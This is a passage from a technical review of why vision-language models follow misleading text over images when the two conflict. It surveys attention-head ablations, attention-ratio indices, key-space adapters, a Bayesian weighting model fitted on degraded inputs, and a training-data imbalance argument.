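|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, image | 91.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 73.5% |
| Pascal VOC, caption | 86.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, image | 34.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, caption | 98.3% | 98.1% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
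| CUB-Color, image | 59.4% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 40.3% |
| CUB-Color, caption | 78.1% | 73.2% | 43.5% | 95.6% |

Strengthening the image head helped the model resist false captions but made it much worse at reporting what a caption says. A test that used only false captions would have missed this harm. The router head mostly avoided the trade-off, except on CUB-Color, a set of questions about the colours of birds. The researchers chose the heads using Pascal VOC, so the gains on CIFAR-10 are better evidence that a router head has a general function.

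Even so, Qwen2.5-VL still got more than half of the CIFAR-10 image questions wrong. These images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so weak visual evidence may be part of the problem. The interventions also cover only one model at one size.

### A blue banana at two sizes

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes. The researchers showed ten models edited pictures, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. The competing answer, "yellow", comes from what the model learned about bananas in training, not from a false passage, so the results may not carry over to misleading text.

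The logit lens tracks how an answer forms by applying the model's output step to the internal state at every layer, as if the model stopped there. In this experiment, it gives scores for "blue" and "yellow" at each layer. The image wins if its colour has the higher score at the final layer. The crossover is where the image's colour takes a stable lead, measured as a share of the model's depth.

| Model | Image wins | Average crossover |
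|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91% | 42% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 91% | 52% |
| InternVL2-8B | 58% | 66% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87% | 37% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 96% | 57% |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that larger models settle on the image's answer earlier and by a wider margin. LLaVA-1.5 is an exception, since its larger version switches to the image's answer later than the smaller one and no more often.

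The gain in InternVL2 is also doubtful, partly because both its encoder and its backbone change. With two of eight wordings of the question, the 26B model's rate fell to 55–57%, about the same as the 8B model's rate with the standard wording. In a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, the paper reports an accuracy of 83.6% rather than 58% for the 8B model, and 88.4% rather than 75% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The later figures probably come from a different way of scoring. If they are closer to the models' actual answers, size helped much less than it appears to in the table.

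The evidence for arbitration comes from comparing right and wrong answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured how far the model's internal state for each edited picture, such as a blue banana, was from its state for the ordinary version. In all ten models, including the 72B one, the distance was about as large when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue". In the seven smaller models, probes could also detect the edited colour early on, with the same confidence whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

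These measures may respond to any difference between the edited and original pictures, not only to colour. The researchers acknowledge that a probe for the specific colour would be a better test. They also report that models succeed more often when the final-layer gap between the two scores is wider, but this adds little because they define success as a gap in the image's favour.

Next they replaced all the internal states at one layer with those from a run on the yellow banana. Between 60% and 84% of the answers switched from the image's colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last position switched at most 1%. In most models, replacing the image positions alone had almost the full effect, so the answer depends on information spread across many image vectors. The new states come from a picture of a yellow banana, for which "yellow" is the right answer, so the switch doesn't show that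 learned knowledge overrides the picture.

Newer models can also list the evidence and then fail to use it. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) asked them about one object in pictures where several fit the description, so no single answer was justified. When asked to list the candidates first, many models named several and then picked one anyway. Marking the candidates in the image barely helped the GPT, GLM, Qwen and Mistral models, while a set procedure for reaching the answer raised their accuracy to 87–91%. Gemini reached 89% on one dataset just by listing the candidates, so the main obstacle may differ between models.

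### Heads that copy a false number

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests how three 7B models respond to misleading text. Each model first counted objects in pictures, and the researchers kept the cases it got right. They then overstated the number in a request, such as "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three.

The models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they followed the false number in the text in up to 80–90% of cases. One described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less certain of their own counts for these larger groups, even though the counts were correct. Weak perception and a tendency to copy text may therefore both contribute to these errors, and a model that counts with more certainty might resist better without any change in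 how it weighs text.

The researchers then switched off attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average, and ranked the heads by how often the model changed to the true number. Switching off the top three heads in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models had a large effect:

| Model | Followed the false number, before → after | Gave the true number, before → after |
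|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers changed these figures by only a few points. The researchers hadn't used false colours to select the chosen heads, but switching those heads off also made the models follow false colours less often. The rate fell from 99% to 5% for LLaVA-OneVision, but only from 85% to 45% for Janus-Pro. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

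This is strong evidence of a failure of arbitration, because the models could give the right number once a few heads stopped passing on the wrong one. The heads may still be useful, since the test included only pictures that the models had counted correctly. It can't show whether the same change would also make them reject a correct number after a miscount.

The copying probably began in the language model's pretraining and persisted through two different kinds of multimodal training. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both use a Qwen2 backbone but have different encoders and connectors. Their two most influential heads are the same, both in the first layer, and they share five of their top ten. Each backbone has hundreds of heads, so this overlap is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers didn't compare model sizes, and they caution that the heads may work differently in much larger models.

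### Do image and text occupy different regions?

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, look for the cause of text bias in the attention keys. The backbone computes image and text keys with the same matrix, but it learned to compute queries mostly during pretraining on text. If the image keys lie in a different region from the text keys, queries may match the text keys better, and the text then gets more attention even when the answer is in the image.

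The maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart the distributions of image keys and text keys are, and is close to zero when they match. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, it was between 0.57 and 0.95, compared with at most 0.09 between two groups of keys of the same kind.

Text keys and image keys are clearly separate, but separation alone doesn't favour text, because queries could match the image keys just as well. A direct test would compare the query-key scores for text and images.

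As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues built an adapter that corrects the keys for image and text separately:

K = H·W + α · [g · ΔK_image + (1 − g) · ΔK_text]

Here H contains the internal states, W is the original key matrix, the two ΔK terms are small trained corrections, and α sets their strength. A small gate network computes g for each token. Training pushes g towards 1 for image tokens and towards 0 for text tokens, so each token mostly receives the correction for its type. A further training penalty draws the image and text keys closer together, and another preserves the relations among the image keys.

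The adapter moved the keys closer together and usually beat ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on general benchmarks, but the separation between keys may not have been the main problem. On WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.1% with ordinary LoRA, 68.2% with only the penalty for separation, 69.9% with only the gate training, and 70.8% with the full adapter. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, either the penalty or the gate training alone gave most of the gain. The adapter also has slightly more trainable parameters than LoRA. Zheng and colleagues mention a control with an equal number of parameters, but their appendix doesn't report its results.

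Their only systematic test with distracting text used the irrelevant passages from Deng and colleagues:

| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: original / LoRA / adapter | Qwen3-VL-8B: original / LoRA / adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 68.4% / 71.0% / 71.8% | 70.7% / 71.8% / 72.2% |
| Documents | 91.6% / 91.2% / 91.9% | 92.8% / 92.6% / 93.5% |
| Brands | 1.6% / 2.5% / 5.2% | 0.9% / 1.9% / 3.0% |

The adapter beat LoRA by less than a point on photographs and documents, and both models still failed almost completely on brands. Without results for misleading text, there is little reason yet to think that separate key regions make models easy to mislead.

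The adapter also outperformed LoRA in Qwen2.5-VL at 3B, 7B, 32B and 72B, by 1.3 to 5 points, with no trend by size. That test used MMStar, a general benchmark without conflicting inputs.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Bias*, propose a different explanation, based on vector length. Image vectors are much longer than text vectors when they enter the backbone. In the common Pre-Norm design, each layer adds an update to the existing vector, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Image vectors may therefore adapt more slowly. When Li and colleagues corrected the mismatch in LLaVA-1.5, its scores improved on multimodal and even text-only benchmarks, but better general scores don't show that a model resists false text.

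### Why attention scores can mislead

A model can give most of its attention to text without relying on what the text says. Many claims about text bias are based on the share of attention each input receives, such as the 81% that went to text in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) reports that text received over 90% of the attention even when image tokens outnumbered text tokens, and that the pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the image with noise or removed it. Most of the attention went to special tokens that carry no content, not to the question or the picture.

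Attention to the image is just as hard to interpret. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* that high attention falls on the same regions of an image whatever the text asks about.

Other researchers divide attention by the number of tokens. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, define an index for this purpose:

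index = (A_text / N_text) / (A_image / N_image)

The index divides the average attention per text token by the average attention per image token. Each average is the total attention that the input receives (A) divided by its number of tokens (N), so a value above 1 means that the average text token receives more attention than the average image token. If 50 text tokens together receive half of the attention and 1,000 image tokens receive the other half, the index is 20, even though neither input receives more attention overall. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the index was 33, yet the image received 54.4% of the attention.

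The index also grows with the number of image tokens. He, Liao and colleagues object in *Diagnosing the Curse* (ICLR 2026) that higher resolution can therefore make text dominance look extreme. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on images from 112 by 112 to 896 by 896 pixels. The largest images have sides eight times as long as the smallest and produce about 64 times as many tokens, so the index would rise about 64-fold even if each input kept the same share of attention.

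Wu and colleagues' own experiments support the objection. Repeating the sound tokens ten times for Qwen2-Audio-7B added no information but raised the index in the late layers from 1.2 to 8.7. They present the index as a diagnostic statistic, not a measure of how much an input influences the answer.

He and colleagues instead compare cases with similar numbers of tokens and give more weight to the layers that contribute to correct answers. They report that this removes the false trend. Their method still measures attention, though, and needs checking against what models do when their inputs conflict.

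Comparing the original index with behaviour gives a poor result. The table sets the values for Qwen2.5-VL from Wu and colleagues beside the vision ratios that Zhang and colleagues found on MC²:

| Model | Index, early layers | Index, middle layers | Index, late layers | Vision ratio on MC² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.3 | 21.1 | 33.1 | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.8 | 55.0 | 26.0 | 67.9% |
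| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.3 | 92.2 | 24.5 | 78.6% |

In the early and middle layers, text appears most dominant in the largest model, even though that model follows the image most often. Only the late layers show the expected order. The two columns come from different questions, but the index is still weak evidence about the effect of size because its direction can change with the layer.

The index doesn't fit the key-space explanation well either. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the separation between image and text keys shrinks from about 0.9 in an early layer to 0.06 in a middle one, while the index rises ninefold.

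### What comes from the design and what from training

The models in these studies share a design in which image and text vectors compete for attention inside one backbone. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image and text keys occupy separate regions and text tokens receive more attention per token, yet on MC² LLaVA favoured the text and Qwen favoured the image. The size of the key separation doesn't explain this difference, because LLaVA's is larger in one of Zheng and colleagues' early-layer comparisons and smaller in another. The shared design may make text bias more likely, but it can't explain why the models favour different inputs.

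Nooralahzadeh and colleagues regard the gap between encoding and answering as a structural feature of models with a connector, because it persists at 72 billion parameters. Its persistence is a reason to doubt that size alone will remove it. But every model they tested has both a connector and a backbone pretrained on text, so their results can't separate the effect of the design from that of the training.

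The evidence for training is more direct. The shared copying heads suggest that the backbone's pretraining plays a role, and fine-tuning can change which input a model follows without changing its design. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing models to reduce the errors that misleading prompts cause, without a loss on other visual tests. The separation between keys also depends partly on training, since the matrices that produce the keys are learned and further training narrowed the gap.

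A design change could still help, and Li and colleagues' correction to LLaVA-1.5 offers a way to test this. If the corrected and original models had the same data and training, testing both on false captions would show whether the mismatch in vector length makes a model easier to mislead.

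## Formal accounts of which input wins

A model may follow a false passage because the textual evidence is strong or because the model weights text heavily, and a larger model could improve on either. Barua and colleagues separate the two causes with a rule that psychologists use to predict what people perceive when two senses disagree.

### From Bayes' rule to two weights

The rule concerns a question q, a passage t that supports the answer a_T, and an image v that supports a different answer a_V. The model's preference when it has both inputs is

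s_J = log [ P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q) ]

The text's answer is more likely when s_J is positive, the image's answer is more likely when it is negative, and the two are equally likely when it is zero. If these are the only two options, the probability of the text's answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−s_J)).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer after seeing some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if that answer were right. Taking the ratio of the two answers and then the logarithm gives

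s_J = log [ P(t, v | a_T) / P(t, v | a_V) ] + π₀

All these probabilities also depend on the question, which the formula omits for brevity. The prior π₀ is the model's preference between the answers given only the question. In the example of the blue sky and the passage that calls it grey, that preference is probably for blue, so π₀ would be negative.

The first assumption is that, for any given answer, the model treats the passage and the image as independent evidence. Their joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

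s_J = e_T + e_V + π₀

Here e_T, the evidence from the text, is log [P(t | a_T) / P(t | a_V)], and e_V is the same quantity for the image. Normally e_T is positive and e_V is negative. Neither can be observed directly, but the model's preference with the passage alone is e_T + π₀, so subtracting the prior π₀ gives e_T. Subtracting π₀ from the preference with the image alone gives e_V.

This version counts each input as heavily in combination as on its own. The second assumption relaxes that by giving each kind of input an integration weight, which is the same for every example in a dataset:

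s_J = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

If β_T / β_V is above 1, the model weights text more heavily than images. The strength of the evidence varies across examples, so a model with fixed weights can still follow the text in one case and the image in another.

### The test on damaged inputs

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on four small models and 2,765 conflicts. Of these, 1,000 are questions about documents and 1,000 are about everyday photographs, both with false passages from Deng and colleagues. The other 765 are about real-world scenes, with passages written by Gemini 3 Flash. The team used six levels of blur for each image and six levels of corruption for each passage, replacing up to 100% of its words with random ones, which gave 36 versions of every conflict.

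They fitted the two weights on versions with at most one damaged input, then predicted the models' preferences on new conflicts with both inputs damaged. The table shows R², the share of the variation in preferences that each rule explains:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only the input with the stronger preference | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
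| Add both inputs at full weight | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add both inputs with fitted weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
| Fitted weights plus an interaction term | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |
| Fitted weights, free prior weight and constant | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.690 | 0.866 |

The models therefore seem to use a weighted blend of their inputs rather than choose one. The interaction term, a multiple of e_T · e_V, adds almost nothing. A model that gave a passage less weight when the picture clearly contradicted it would need this term, so these models apparently give a passage about the same weight whether or not the picture is clear.

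The weights also applied to other kinds of damage. When Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to be vaguer, the old weights predicted the new preferences almost as well as newly fitted ones (within 0.021 in R²).

The rule explains Gemma3-4B less well than the other models, and Qwen3.5-4B gives its prior only about half to two thirds of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. The scores compare two given answers, not what a model would write freely. When the models reasoned first and then chose between the two answers, their choice matched the score in 75–82% of the cases where the order of the options didn't affect the choice.

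### Why a model that favours images can follow text

On undamaged photograph questions, Qwen3.5-4B had an average e_T of 6.13 and an average e_V of −3.01, so the text evidence was 2.03 times as strong as the visual evidence. The fitted weights were 0.426 for text and 0.756 for images, a ratio of 0.563. Multiplying the two ratios gives

2.03 × 0.563 ≈ 1.14

The text therefore has a slight advantage, although the model gives visual evidence almost twice as much weight. With the average prior of −0.15, the predicted score is about 0.18, which gives the text's answer a probability of 55%.

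The same calculation gives 0.95 for documents and 1.94 for real-world scenes. The model's preference changes mainly because the evidence ratio rises from 1.44 on documents to 2.88 on scenes, while the weight ratio stays between 0.56 and 0.68 on all three kinds of question.

On undamaged inputs, text was stronger evidence than images for all four models on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. This is partly because the passage states its answer outright, while the picture needs interpretation. The models favoured the intended answer in 92–96% of cases when given only the passage, but in 69–91% when given only the image. The averages for visual evidence therefore include pictures that were ambiguous or that a model misread. Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" described by Deng and colleagues is largely due to stronger textual evidence.

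### Two ways in which size could help

Take an invented small model with e_T = 4, e_V = −2, β_T = 0.6, β_V = 1 and no prior preference. Its score is

0.6 × 4 + 1 × (−2) = +0.4

The text's answer has a probability of about 60%. Now suppose a larger model reads the picture better, so that e_V is −3, and everything else stays the same:

0.6 × 4 + 1 × (−3) = −0.6

The image's answer now has a probability of about 65%. Better perception has reversed the answer without any change in how the model weighs text against images.

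A different large model might read the picture no better than the small model but give text less weight, with β_T at 0.35. Its score is 0.35 × 4 − 2 = −0.6, the same as the first large model's, so this question can't distinguish the two. They would differ on a picture that neither reads better than the small model does. The model with better perception would go back to following the false passage, while the model with the lower text weight would still follow the image.

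The lower weight is a disadvantage when the passage is right. If a model misreads a picture with e_V = −2 and a true passage provides e_T = 4, the passage corrects the mistake at a text weight of 0.6 but not at 0.35. Better perception does not have this disadvantage, because it makes misreadings rarer and leaves the influence of true text unchanged.

### What changed in larger models

Barua and colleagues repeated the analysis on larger models, one from each of three of the families. The rule again fitted well, with R² between 0.76 and 0.87. The table's last column is the product of the two ratios, and a value above 1 favours text before the prior is taken into account.

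| Family | Questions | Text evidence / visual evidence | Text weight / image weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B → 7B | Documents | 1.36 → 1.20 | 1.06 → 0.97 | 1.45 → 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B → 7B | Photographs | 1.40 → 1.31 | 1.45 → 1.00 | 2.03 → 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B → 7B | Scenes | 2.66 → 2.42 | 1.44 → 1.03 | 3.82 → 2.48 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B → 9B | Documents | 1.44 → 1.46 | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
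| Qwen3.5, 4B → 9B | Photographs | 2.03 → 2.01 | 0.56 → 0.58 | 1.14 → 1.16 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B → 9B | Scenes | 2.88 → 3.39 | 0.68 → 0.66 | 1.94 → 2.25 |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 12B | Documents | 1.58 → 1.29 | 0.96 → 0.86 | 1.52 → 1.11 |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 12B | Photographs | 1.41 → 1.85 | 1.04 → 0.80 | 1.47 → 1.47 |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 12B | Scenes | 3.77 → 3.03 | 1.27 → 0.90 | 4.78 → 2.72 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, both ratios moved towards the image. On photographs and scenes, most of the gain came from the weights. In Gemma 3, the weights moved towards the image on all three kinds of question, but on photographs the text evidence became relatively stronger and cancelled the gain. In Qwen3.5, more than doubling the parameters barely changed the weight ratio, and on scenes the text's advantage grew.

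The separate weights change more consistently with model size than their ratio does. The image weight rose in all nine comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.13. In Qwen3.5 the text weight rose too, so the ratio hardly changed. Larger models may therefore use more information from the image in their combined answer, but that protects them from false text only if they don't also use more information from the text.

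For the larger models, Barua and colleagues report only the ratio of textual to visual evidence, so a lower ratio could mean stronger visual evidence or weaker textual evidence. Each family has only two sizes, none above 12 billion parameters, and the two models may differ in training. The Gemma 3 models share an encoder, so encoder size can't explain the shift in Gemma's weights.

### Relative uncertainty

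An earlier account uses the model's uncertainty instead of its evidence. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families on pictures of coloured shapes with false descriptions. They could make the picture harder by showing a small triangle among 70 other shapes instead of one clear triangle, and the text harder by describing the triangle as the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings instead of calling it blue.

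They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's answer:

H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of each possible answer token y. A model that is sure of "red" has an entropy of 0, and one that is evenly split between "red" and "orange" has an entropy of 0.69. They computed H for the text alone and the image alone, and compared the two:

relative uncertainty = 2 · (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

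The value lies between −2 and 2 and is negative when the model is surer of the text. All six models followed the text steadily less often as it became more uncertain relative to the image, but they differed in the value at which they followed each input half the time. The researchers call this value the balance point and treat it as the model's inherent preference. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so they favoured the image unless the text was clearly easier. The LLaVA models' balance points were near or above zero.

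This can change how we rank models. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL on these pictures, the reverse of their order on MC². But Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images, as its more negative balance point shows. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often because these pictures were easier for it.

The researchers found that LLaVA-1.5-13B was generally less uncertain about the pictures than the 7B version. Better perception would make it harder to mislead, even if its balance point stayed the same.

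Both accounts hold that a model's choice depends on the inputs and on a bias of its own, but evidence strength is a more informative measure than relative uncertainty. Relative uncertainty is −1 when the entropies are 0.5 for the text and 1.5 for the image, and also when they are 0.05 and 0.15, even though the model is nearly certain of both answers in the second case. Entropy also doesn't show which answers are competing. A model that splits its probability between "red" and "orange" is uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't favor a passage that says "blue".

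The comparison of rules by Barua and colleagues is evidence against models switching to whichever input they are surer of, although switching would also produce a steady fall in text-following. Neither account gives a model one fixed bias, since the balance points varied considerably between datasets and the weight ratio of Qwen2.5-VL-3B ranged from 1.06 to 1.45.

### Right answers on weak evidence

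A model can answer correctly from an image and still have only weak evidence for its answer. Pan and colleagues blurred the MC² images for Qwen3-VL-8B and measured its accuracy from the image alone, then added the false passages:

| Image | Correct from the image alone | Followed the image, with false passage | Followed the text, with false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
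| Mild blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Medium blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Heavy blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

Mild blur lowered the model's accuracy by only about one point, but it made the model follow the text more often than the image. With heavy blur, the model could still answer almost two thirds of the questions from the image alone, yet it followed the image in only 3% of conflicts. In Barua and colleagues' terms, the blur probably moved e_V closer to zero without changing its sign in most cases.

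This reopens the question of why LLaVA-NeXT-34B resists misleading text better than the 7B model, although it is only slightly more accurate on ordinary photograph questions. If accuracy is a poor guide to evidence strength, the 34B model may get much stronger evidence from the pictures while answering only a few more questions correctly.

The same doubt applies to Billa's conclusion that audio models weigh speech badly. The models follow false transcripts of recordings they can understand, and Billa reasons that if poor comprehension were the cause, those that understood speech better would follow text less. But a recording can provide weaker evidence than a written transcript of the same words, even when the model understands both. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to measure the evidence from the recording and the transcript separately, as Barua and colleagues did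 for images.

### Do more capable models weigh inputs better?

Fitted weights describe what a model does, not what it should do. For estimates of a quantity, there is a standard for comparison. If a model's estimates from text vary with variance σ²_text and those from images with variance σ²_image, and the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives text a share of

w_text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

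With variances of 1 and 4, text should get a weight of 0.8 and the image 0.2.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) compared nine models against this standard. The models estimated positions, lengths and distances from text, images or both. More accurate models generally behaved more like a Bayesian observer, which gives some reason to expect stronger models to weight inputs better. But GPT-5 Mini was perfectly accurate with text and still combined it inefficiently with images. Because both inputs described the same quantity, these tests measure how well models use a second source, not how well they resist a false one.

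In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave six vision-language models conflicting inputs. The models gave more weight to the more reliable input, but they adjusted this weighting only 11 to 82% as strongly as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text.

Xie and Alanwar also tested models that control robots, and found that training can remove an input's influence entirely. One model carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the written instruction identified the task, but in none when the scene's layout had already identified the task during training. In those same scenes, a second family of robot models followed a changed instruction in 28% of trials. An input's influence can therefore depend on whether the model ever needed that input during training.

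### An excess of text-only training data

Deng and colleagues argue theoretically that text bias comes from the balance of the training data, and they give the full argument and proof in their appendix, *Supplementary Material of Words or Vision*. They consider a model trained on N text-only and M multimodal examples, with parameters that minimise the average error over all of them. They assume that examples of each kind are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and they limit the size of the weight matrices, how sharply the activation and error functions can change, and how large an error can be.

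With high probability, and ignoring constant factors, the expected errors then stay below these limits:

text-only error ≤ a_text + [M / (N + M)] · d + g

multimodal error ≤ a_multi + [N / (N + M)] · d + g

The term a is the lowest error any permitted parameters could achieve on that kind of data. The term d is the largest gap any permitted parameters could produce between the text-only and multimodal errors, and g is the error due to learning from a limited sample.

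The middle term arises because training minimises the error on a mixture of text-only and multimodal examples. Text-only examples are the wrong kind of data for multimodal questions, and they make up N / (N + M) of the mixture. If 95 of every 100 examples are text-only, the multimodal limit includes 0.95d and the text-only limit includes 0.05d. Developers usually start from a language model trained on huge amounts of text, so N is much larger than M. Deng and colleagues suggest that this imbalance leaves models with larger errors on multimodal data and may make them favour text.

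The formula gives little reason to expect a larger model to solve the problem. If the larger model can do everything the smaller one can, a_multi can't rise and may fall. But d is a maximum over all permitted parameters, so it can't fall, and the limit on g can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The share N / (N + M) doesn't depend on model size. Collecting more data in the same proportions reduces g but leaves the middle term unchanged, so, on this account, developers should change the proportions.

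However, the theorem is only weak support for text bias. Its formulas give upper limits on error, and a higher limit doesn't mean a higher error. The theorem also doesn't cover conflicts between inputs, and a model could do badly on multimodal questions without preferring text. And it assumes a single round of training on mixed data, whereas most developers train the language model first and add images later.

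The proportion of text-only training data does not easily explain Deng and colleagues' own fine-tuning results. Their 1,000 samples can hardly have changed that proportion, yet they made LLaVA-NeXT-7B far more resistant to misleading text. With more fine-tuning data, the text preference ratio for false text fell from 58% to 25%, while the ratio for true text stayed fairly steady. What a model learns about conflicting inputs seems to matter more than how many training examples contain images.

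The training argument and the Bayesian account are partly compatible. Too little multimodal training could leave a model with weak visual evidence, a low image weight or both, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between these. But an imbalance in training isn't needed to explain why text wins in Barua and colleagues' results, because a passage that states the answer can be stronger evidence than a picture even for an unbiased model. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash also give images more weight than text on every dataset, so unless their developers used unusually little text-only data, an excess of text in training doesn't necessarily make a model give text more weight.
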